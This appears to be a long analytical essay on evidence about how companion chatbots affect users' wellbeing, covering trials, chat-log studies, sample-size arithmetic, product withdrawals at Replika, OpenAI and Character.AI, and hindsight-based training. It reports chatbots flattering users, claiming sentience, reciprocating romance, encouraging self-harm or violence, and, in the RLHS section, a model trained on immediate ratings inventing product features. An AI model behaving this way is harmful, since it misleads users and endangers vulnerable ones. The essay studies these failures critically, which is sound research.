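In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also became about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. They did not find the warm versions more helpful.

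After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on people's health. The effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A company that judged a warm chatbot by first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy it later, and one that judged it by their wish to continue would overestimate how much it helps them.

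Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that about 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over the month but missed it more, which they describe as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11. The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", but that name is too strong because the pattern isn't a diagnosis, and random variation in the two sets of ratings would put some people in this group anyway. Sadness at parting also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

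### The comparison with what would have happened otherwise

Measuring someone's wellbeing before and after a month of chatbot use isn't enough, because life changes for other reasons. The effect is:

Outcome with the chatbot − outcome with what the person would otherwise have done

Suppose the woman rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10 on the first night and at 5 after a month of nightly chats. The company could report an improvement of 2 points. But people often recover from a break-up with time, and the same conversations could have left her more or less lonely depending on what she would have done without them. If she would have spent those evenings with her sister and reached 4, the chatbot left her 1 point lonelier. If she would have lain awake alone and stayed at 6, it left her 1 point less lonely.

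This is the main argument of Ben Tappin's essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, which applies it to the experiments on sycophancy. The finding that chatbots affirm people 49% more often than humans do relies, like ELEPHANT's baseline, on replies from strangers, not from the friends or spouses people would more likely ask. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Tappin argues that the study can't show whether people would be better off without the chatbot, because it compares more sycophancy with less, though he doesn't think it is a bad study.

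The right comparison depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to keep chatbots away from a group of people needs to know what those people would do instead. A product team choosing between two tones needs to compare those tones, because its users will get one or the other. The sycophancy experiments have a different weakness for that team, because their comparison chatbot condemns users and no company would release one like that. A balanced chatbot would be a more useful comparison.

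The choice of comparison matters a great deal for loneliness. Tappin summarises a series of experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that set OpenAI's models against several alternatives:

| What the other group did | Result |
|---|---|
| Talked to an anonymous stranger online for 15 minutes | Loneliness fell by about the same amount in both groups |
| Watched YouTube for 15 minutes | Loneliness fell only with the chatbot |
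| Sat with their thoughts for 15 minutes | Loneliness fell only with the chatbot |
| Had no chatbot session, over a week of daily reports | The chatbot group was less lonely on most days, but not all |
| Wrote in a journal | The chatbot group was less lonely |
| Spent time with friends or family | Not tested |

These results are evidence that a chatbot can ease loneliness for a while, which is a real benefit for someone whose alternative at one in the morning is YouTube. The results don't show what happens after months of use, and Tappin criticises some of the design and analysis. They also don't include a comparison with friends and family, which would matter most to the woman's sister.

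The same issue affects trials of chatbots built for treatment. In a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts tuned for mental health care, people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than a control group. But the researchers told the control group they were on a waiting list, which may itself make people feel worse. The trial therefore suggests that Therabot is better than waiting, and some patients do face months of waiting. It doesn't show that Therabot matches a therapist, as some of the publicity implied, or that an ordinary assistant would have the same effect. The benefits may also fade. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review for Virginia's legislature by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a study of therapeutic chatbots in which symptoms had improved after two months but the benefit was negligible after three.

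Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to have daily chatbot conversations about either personal and emotional topics or British politics. After four weeks, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers also followed 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. Emotional conversations may therefore have used up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial, rather than harming them. The comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the daily or the single-conversation study.

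### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of a commercial chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups, with no control group that went without the chatbot.

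Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the amount of time people spent socialising. The study had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The differences between the randomised groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people ended 0.04 points less lonely with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.03 points less lonely with the engaging voice. Those assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, the engaging voice lowered the score by 0.11 points compared with text, and assigning personal topics lowered it by 0.06 points compared with letting people choose. These results count against the assumption that a more human-sounding chatbot must do more harm.

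However, these results come from calculations that hold daily use constant, and the voices affected daily use. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. If a feature hurts people by keeping them talking, comparing only people who talked for equal lengths of time hides the harm. An assessor investigating engagement should also ask for the unadjusted difference between the groups.

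The finding that attracted most concern was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study shows only a correlation. Long conversations may make people lonely, but loneliness may also lead people to talk for longer, or something else, such as a break-up in the second week, could cause both. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which accounts for existing loneliness but not for people whose lives got worse during the month.

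### Following advice without benefiting from it

A chatbot's advice can also change what people do without making them happier. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

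Personal advice briefly lowered people's wellbeing, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. By the follow-up, they were no better or worse off than the control group. A company that reported only how many people acted on its chatbot's advice would have a high figure without showing that the advice helped them.

The trial compared one chatbot conversation with another, so it can't show whether both helped or neither did. One session may also be too little to change anyone's life. Participants didn't always see what GPT-4o wrote, because a second model checked each reply and replaced those it flagged as harmful. Without that check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

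When GPT-4o had access to people's personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it had none. Those who got personalised advice also reported higher wellbeing than those who got impersonal advice. In the month-long British trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on emotional or social health, although participants came to see it as slightly more of a friend. The two trials personalised the chatbot in different ways, so both results could be right.

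In September 2026, Google DeepMind compared two methods of personalisation in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in, and a third had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, changed mainly with repeated use and not with personalisation. But personalisation did affect what people disclosed and how they received advice. Asking a chatbot for advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other humans.

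Five days is a short time to detect a change in someone's relationships, and again every group used a chatbot. The tested chatbot may also have been gentler than some products. In a pilot, it sometimes made conversations more emotional than they needed to be, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this. That was right for the participants, but the trial can't show how an uncorrected chatbot would have affected them.

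JCOTS describes a trial that comes closer to measuring effects on other relationships. The trial assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different chatbots. People given the sycophantic one reported being less satisfied with their real social interactions, and uncritical affirmation made later conversations with people feel like more effort. If the woman's chatbot always agrees with her, her sister may start to seem difficult by comparison. She could still rate the chatbot highly throughout, because the harm would be to how she feels about her sister.

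### Conversation records and interviews

Trials are rarely long, and researchers can't ethically push people towards a crisis. Records of real use provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The share of thumbs-up among users' ratings was higher for these conversations than across all rated conversations, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

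This agrees with the sycophancy experiments and comes from ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence of cause than they are. Only some users press the rating buttons, and those who ask Claude to make a decision for them may just be pleased to have a finished message to send. The study also classified what a conversation could lead to, not what the user later did. In subject areas with a high risk of disempowerment, months with more use also had higher rates of disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* cautions that this can't show that users want to be disempowered, because the mix of reasons for using Claude may also have changed.

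At the other extreme, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief in faster-than-light travel or that a chatbot had become sentient. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

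After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages.

These records don't establish that romance keeps people talking. A user who is in love with a chatbot will probably both say so and stay for hours, so romantic conversations could run longer even if the romantic messages had no effect. Testing the cause would take an experiment, such as randomly assigning some consenting users to a version that politely declines romance.

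A second difficulty is that the sample contains only people who were harmed and were able to share their records. In nearly every case, the chatbot had claimed feelings or implied that it was sentient. Suppose that 95% of harmed users have seen such a claim. If only 20% of equally heavy but unharmed users have seen one, the claim is an important warning sign, but if 95% of them have, it doesn't help an assessor identify who is at risk. Moore and colleagues have no records from unharmed users, and they say their categories aren't specific to delusions.

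The records are still valuable because they show that serious failures happen to real people and what those failures look like. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. The figures on violence call for more caution because the paper gives two different rates for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another. A model first labelled the messages, and the researchers then checked every one it had flagged as showing suicidal or violent thoughts. They agreed with 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, so a company that counted crises by software alone could get the number badly wrong.

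Interviews can explain why people keep using something they have doubts about. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who already used general assistants for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave interviews, and some also kept a diary for four weeks, joined focus groups or returned for a final interview.

Participants described benefits that the trials barely measure. The chatbot was available when therapists weren't, helped them put feelings into words, and cost little. One had given up therapy because of the price, and others didn't want to burden their friends. Most said that the chatbot filled gaps in their support rather than replacing it. Assessors need this kind of information to choose a fair comparison.

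Users also described drawbacks. One said that the chatbot's continual questions "really made me spiral worse" and that talking to a human therapist then resolved the problem. Another noticed something like withdrawal after cutting back. Several knew that the chatbot flattered them and had told it to stop. Many kept using it because they had no affordable alternative. Their continued use, which a company would record as loyalty, shows only that the chatbot was better than their other options. Some would have preferred a person.

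Vecchione and colleagues also argue that companies have optimised chatbots to deepen engagement. Interviews can't establish this, because users can describe how a closing question feels but don't know why the chatbot asks it. The interviews covered eighteen volunteers who already relied on chatbots, so they can't show how common these experiences are.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

If severe harm is rare, a well-run trial can easily miss it. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would have a mental health crisis during some period without a new feature, and that the feature raises this to 2 in 1,000. The usual aim is a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its "power") and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks, then approximately:

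People needed per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With risks of 0.001 and 0.002, the formula gives about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all. Each tenfold fall in the risk needs about ten times as many people:

| Risk without the feature | Risk with it | People needed per group | Extra people harmed among a billion users |
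|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 100 million |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 100,000 |

The largest trial described above had about 3,000 participants, far fewer than 47,000. With 1,000 people per group, the expected number of crises would be one in the group without the harmful feature and two in the group with it. There is a 39% chance that the group with the feature would have no more crises than the other. A report that such a trial "found no evidence of harm" would be accurate, but it would give readers almost no reason to think the feature is safe.

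Averages can hide severe harm to a few people. If a warm chatbot made 1 person in 100 worse by two standard deviations and left everyone else unchanged, average health would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. The month-long British trial couldn't have distinguished that from zero. Google DeepMind's trial was designed to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could also miss small changes that affect everyone.

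Real trials need even more people than the formula gives. If a questionnaire wrongly identifies 1 healthy person in 100 as being in crisis, false alarms far outnumber real cases, and the trial needs about 180,000 people per group. Dropouts are also a problem. A group of 23,500 with a risk of 2 in 1,000 would have 47 crises. If 5% of the group dropped out, the researchers would be missing data on 1,175 people, and people in crisis are probably more likely than most to stop answering surveys.

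Researchers need fewer participants if they study the people most at risk. Suppose a vulnerable 5% of users account for all the crises, with or without the feature. The feature then raises their risk from 2% to 4%, and about 1,140 of them per group would be enough. It would be wrong to give such people a feature that researchers expect to hurt them, but it may be acceptable to recruit people who already use the feature and remove it for a random half.

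A large company has a simpler option, because it already runs product tests on far more than 47,000 people. The hard part is finding out what happened to them, which requires consent, follow-up surveys and someone to contact those who have left. The same arithmetic limits what critics can conclude. A few dozen terrible cases among a billion users prove that harm can happen, but they don't show that it happens more often than it would have without chatbots.

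### Weighing the benefits and harms

The evidence for benefits is mostly of a different kind from the evidence for harms. Short trials provide evidence of less loneliness for an evening or a week, better mood after a conversation, and, in some trials of treatment tools, fewer symptoms. People also report gains in access and privacy that no questionnaire measured. Experiments support some of the milder harms, such as less willingness to make up after a quarrel and more attachment without better health. Evidence of the most serious harms comes from individual cases. These findings are compatible, since a chatbot could comfort most users and still badly harm a few.

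In August 2026, a JCOTS review similarly found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although a growing number of studies link chatbot use with such harm. It applied the same standard to the benefits, where studies also tend to be small and short. Companies change their products so often that findings about an older chatbot may not apply to its successor.

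The commission still recommended legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and the companies hold most of the information needed to settle the question. That is a judgement about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete, and causal evidence alone can't justify or refute it. A critic could reply that restrictions also carry risks, particularly for people like those in the interviews who have nowhere else to go. This objection applies much less to requiring companies to share data, since doing so takes no support away from anyone.

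Better data would have to include what chatbots replace. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which some users give up the product for a while. If the woman and others like her stopped using chatbots for a month, researchers could see whether they rang their sisters, watched television or lay awake. Researchers would have to repeat the work every few years, because the alternatives change as more people use chatbots, perhaps including the friend she would once have rung at midnight.

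## Choosing changes when users want what may harm them

Companies must make product decisions long before anyone has collected such data. A company that suspects part of how its chatbot offers support is harming people often finds that many of those people want to keep it. Removing it takes away something they value and may depend on, but keeping it means earning money from a suspected harm. Replika, OpenAI and Character.AI have all faced this choice in public.

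### Replika's erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content in the app. Replika had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Its parent company, Luka, strengthened its age checks. It also removed erotic roleplay, a subscription feature, for every user worldwide without telling them. Characters that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to their original companion.

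De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 (0.1%) to 321 (3.3%), and posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The second increase is less certain, because when the researchers read 100 posts related to problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles. Of those 34, 32 blamed the struggles on the removal.

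The researchers then tested whether letting users return to the earlier version helps. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn their companion.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old companion |
|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |

Offering a way back to the earlier version removed a little over a quarter of the mourning that the cold companion caused. Luka's reversal therefore probably helped, but it could not undo the harm. When the companion hadn't changed, the offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Releasing a better model can also cause grief. In another experiment, an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised mourning from 14 to 21.

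### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Users protested the removal within hours. A few days later, chief executive Sam Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users and said the company would track how many people used it to help decide when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

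The restored model did not always answer the people who chose it. On 2 September, OpenAI announced a router that would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that such interventions became a separate grievance for users. A company blog post is poor notice to someone writing about a bereavement. A safer model may give that person better answers, but people in the Replika experiment said they would mourn a companion that suddenly turned cold. OpenAI could reduce the intrusion by explaining each switch in the conversation.

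On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite a second wave of protest. It said only 0.1% of users still used the model each day. That share understates demand among those who had a choice, because free users had no access to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated the number at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to weekly users, the number would be at least 500,000, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI pointed to newer models that let users pick a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

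Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on the social network X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many complaints were about losing the choice, as in "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Wu followed the movement until March 2026 and found 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model. The reason was trust or the continuity of a relationship in 37% of them, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. A post could count towards two reasons.

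These figures describe committed protesters. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's whole collection from 6,270. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go, or who never noticed, had little reason to use the hashtag.

### Character.AI's closure of open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would limit under-18s to two hours a day of open-ended chats and then end those chats. It had allowed teenagers to use them for years, and a mother had sued it over the death of her 14-year-old. According to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), many distressed teenagers wrote in online forums that they were losing "the only 'person' who listens". The company still ended the chats in November and gave teenagers no way to regain access.

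This decision is easier to defend than Luka's, because companies and parents already limit what children may do, and because the company gave some warning. It still has a downside that Character.AI should measure. A teenager who lost a character might have turned to a friend, a less careful app or nobody, and forum posts can't show which was most common.

### What users say in defence of these relationships

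Grief shows that people were attached, but not whether the attachment was good for them. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study of 582 Reddit posts that found people's dependence on Replika resembled that in dysfunctional human relationships. Some of the same users described the app as a safe haven and a base from which to grow.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Their protest would then be a symptom of the problem. This may be true of some users, but a company that assumed it of everyone could dismiss every complaint. A fairer test is whether the wish lasts. If someone who lost GPT-4o in February has managed without it until autumn and still wants it back, their wish is unlikely to be just a symptom of withdrawal.

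Users first point to what the chatbot did for them. One English speaker quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said that the model's warmth had changed their daily life, and a Japanese speaker described it as a friend. A user in Lai's study called it a "safe haven". Users also argue that they are adults who know their own lives, and that a more capable model is no replacement if it doesn't understand them in the same way. In Wu's study, a quarter of the posts that gave reasons appealed to wider values, including accessibility and equality.

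The argument is strongest for people with few alternatives. "Ring a friend" is poor advice for someone who is housebound, finds speech exhausting or has outlived their friends. Psychiatric Times acknowledges that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness among isolated and homebound people, and that people with autism or social anxiety can use them to practise conversation. The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that ostracised or neurodivergent users might benefit in similar ways. These clinicians are speaking on other people's behalf, so a company planning a withdrawal should ask disabled users directly.

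The clinical reply is that short-term relief may do harm later. Psychiatric Times refers to early evidence that using a companion chatbot as a substitute for human relationships makes it harder to return to them. It also warns that a chatbot that always agrees can reinforce delusions, suicidal feelings and eating disorders. Johnson adds that people who relied on a model lose their support system when the company withdraws it.

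The available trials can't settle the matter for either side. In the month-long British trial, a warmer chatbot didn't improve emotional health, but the participants were adults in general and the trial compared one chatbot with another. That is weak evidence about a housebound person who would otherwise have no one to talk to. The danger of suddenly losing the chatbot is a reason for the company to plan any withdrawal carefully, but not in itself a reason for the user to stop using it.

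### Whether a reversal respects users or protects revenue

A company that restores a feature after protests may be respecting its users, protecting its income, or both. *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) treats the return of the older ChatGPT model as a sign that friendliness drives engagement and revenue. That is plausible, but the article gives no sales figures to support it.

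Luka's decision fits either motive. It limited its offer to existing users, who were the only people to have lost a companion but also the ones demanding refunds. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If it had been concerned mainly about attachment, it might have given free users at least a few weeks with the old model, though that would have cost money. Altman's promise to watch usage also suggests that the number of users mattered more than how much each user depended on the model.

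An assessor needs evidence from situations where the motives conflict. Several records would help:

- **Forecasts made before the decision.** The company may have estimated cancellations and refunds but not distress.
- **Treatment of people who bring in no money.** Extending the offer to free users, or refunding people who want to leave, is costly and therefore informative.
- **Follow-up.** A company concerned about users would ask them three months later how they were sleeping and whom they were seeing, as well as whether they had renewed.
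- **What would have changed its mind.** If evidence of harm could not have stopped the reversal, respect for users' interests was not the main reason for it.

A company's motive for reversing a change matters mostly because it helps predict the company's next decision. The motive doesn't settle whether the reversal is good for users, who can benefit from one made for money or stay in a harmful dependence because of one made out of respect. To measure the effect, the company could restore the old version for a random half of the consenting users who ask for it, and compare the two groups after a few months.

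### Comparing the available changes

Companies have options besides keeping or removing a feature. The table does not rank these options because the right choice depends on how serious the harm is and who bears it.

| Change | Possible benefit | Main cost | Intrusion on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less flattery | Better decisions and fairer treatment of absent people | Some users find the chatbot cold | Low, if it stays kind |
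| Break reminders | A chance to notice the time | People learn to dismiss them | Low |
| Referral to people | Help that a chatbot can't give | Can feel like rejection, and some people have nobody to call | Low once, higher when repeated |
| Choice of personality | People keep a manner that suits them | Some will choose the flattery that harms them | Very low |
| Limits the user sets in advance | A calm decision can hold at 1 a.m. | The company loses use, and the limit may block someone in need | Low, because the user chose it |
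| Age-based rules | Stronger protection for children | Misjudged ages, and lost support for some teenagers | High |
| Notice before withdrawing a model | Time to say goodbye and find other support | Running an old model for longer | None |
| Launch vetoes based on wellbeing | Fewer harmful versions reach anyone | Delay and slower growth | None for individuals, though the company decides for everyone |

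Few of these changes have measured effects on people's lives. Reducing flattery has the best support, from the sycophancy experiments described earlier, and Anthropic's progress with relationship guidance shows that it is feasible. Personality menus have no comparable evidence. They might have softened the loss of GPT-4o, but a warmth setting only adjusts a chatbot's tone and doesn't bring back the companion users remember.

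Limits set in advance deal most directly with the conflict between what a person wants when calm and what they want late at night. If the woman whose partner has moved out asks the app to close at midnight, it could let her cancel the limit but delay the change until the next day. Crisis help would have to stay available. This respects her own decision, and the company doesn't have to decide what her real interests are.

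Giving users notice is easier. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users almost no notice in 2025 and about two weeks in 2026. Two weeks may be enough to save old conversations, but it is short for someone who needs to find a therapist. Vetoes work earlier, before anyone becomes attached to a harmful version. Their benefit is hard to measure because nobody experiences the harm that a veto prevents, so the company should record what it blocked and why.

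### ChatGPT for Teens

The fullest public test of live safeguards concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the system automatically places people in the teen version if they give an age in that range or if it estimates that they are under 18. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports that this version has stronger restrictions on self-harm and on romantic or sexual chats.

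Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* uses more than 4,000 prompts in total to compare ChatGPT before and after the launch. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the mental health prompts warranted pointing the teenager to help.

| What the reply contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
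| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

With 201 prompts, chance could easily explain the three-point fall in the third row but probably not the ten-point fall in hotlines. The launch may not have caused either fall, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The testers were adults playing teenagers, and nobody measured whether real teenagers followed a referral.

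Closing questions can keep people talking, so removing questions might seem sensible, but it can also remove safety checks. Before the launch, nearly every ChatGPT reply to these 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards only 13% did, yet ChatGPT still ended crisis replies with invitations to continue, such as "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

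Other safeguards rarely operated or were easy to avoid:

- **Break reminders.** Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that they split across several chats, so a user who keeps opening new chats may never see one.
- **Quiet Hours.** A parent can close the app overnight, but a teenager can reopen it by changing the device's time zone.
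- **Alerts to parents.** More than a dozen newly linked accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours first. Some of them had been.
- **Age estimates.** Testers posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, including statements that the user was 13, none of the accounts had moved to the teen version.

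The teen version refused explicit sexual roleplay, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. But it remained friendly in ways OpenAI had promised to curb. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one.

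These results suggest that OpenAI can't reliably switch off all of ChatGPT's harmful features. That weakens the argument in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch them off at will and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. Adults also have a stronger claim than teenagers to decide for themselves. But Elgan is right that age is a poor reason to withhold optional protections. An adult who wants the app to close at midnight should have that option too.

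### OpenAI's plans for adult content

OpenAI has also proposed allowing adults to have erotic conversations, provided it could keep minors out. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported on 6 September that, after repeated delays, the project had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained.

The case for an adult mode is that consenting adults should be able to choose such conversations, as many Replika users did. The main obstacle is the age estimates, which could admit the 13-year-olds in Common Sense Media's test. A stricter check, such as an identity document, would exclude more children but require adults to link their identity to very private conversations. Replika's experience is another reason to settle this before launch, because once people have formed sexual relationships with a chatbot, correcting a mistake means taking those relationships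 away.

### Training on judgements made in hindsight

A company could also try to prevent the problem during training by rewarding advice that people still value later. Most ratings are collected too early to measure this. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT interrupted a simulated psychosis conversation to ask which of two replies the user preferred. Someone experiencing psychosis is poorly placed to judge which reply will help.

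Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators what happened after the advice before asking for a rating. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The method has five steps:

1. The chatbot advises a real or simulated user.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A "world model", which is another AI model, simulates the consequences of that decision.
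4. An evaluator sees the consequences and says which of two interactions was better.
5. The company trains the chatbot on these judgements in the usual way.

The reasoning depends on whose prediction the rating uses. Let *U* be the total value to the user of what follows the conversation, with later moments counting for somewhat less:

*U* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r* is the value of each moment and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. An immediate rating reflects the *U* that the user expects, which the chatbot can raise by making things sound better than they are. A hindsight rating reflects the *U* that follows in the simulation. If the world model doesn't take the chatbot's words as input, the chatbot can improve the simulated outcome only by leading the user to a better decision, not by exaggerating.

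Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. The chatbot knew the features of three products, but the user had to ask about them. Each decision scored 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the user needed. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons by simulated users. When these users gave their ratings immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the decision score fell below zero. One model generated claims that televisions had a resolution they lacked.

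They then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways. After deciding, buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

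A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. The improvement carried over only slightly to sycophancy. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667.

Support is much harder than shopping because no table lists the consequences. Suppose the woman asks whether to send her former partner a message tonight. An evaluator would give the advice 5 if the message led to a good talk, 1 if it led to a row, and 3 if she waited until morning. If the chance of a row is *p*, advising her to send it earns 5 − 4*p* on average, which beats advising her to wait whenever *p* is below 0.5. If the real chance is 70%, sending earns 2.2 and waiting is better. But if the world model puts the chance at 30%, sending appears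 to earn 3.8, and training teaches the chatbot to encourage her. The chatbot has no incentive to cause this error, but it still learns the wrong advice from it. A world model that learned about relationships from romantic fiction might make the same error in thousands of conversations.

Hindsight also doesn't remove the chatbot's influence on the person judging. The evaluator still remembers the conversation, and someone changed by months of flattery may not regret losing a friend. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptive simulations.

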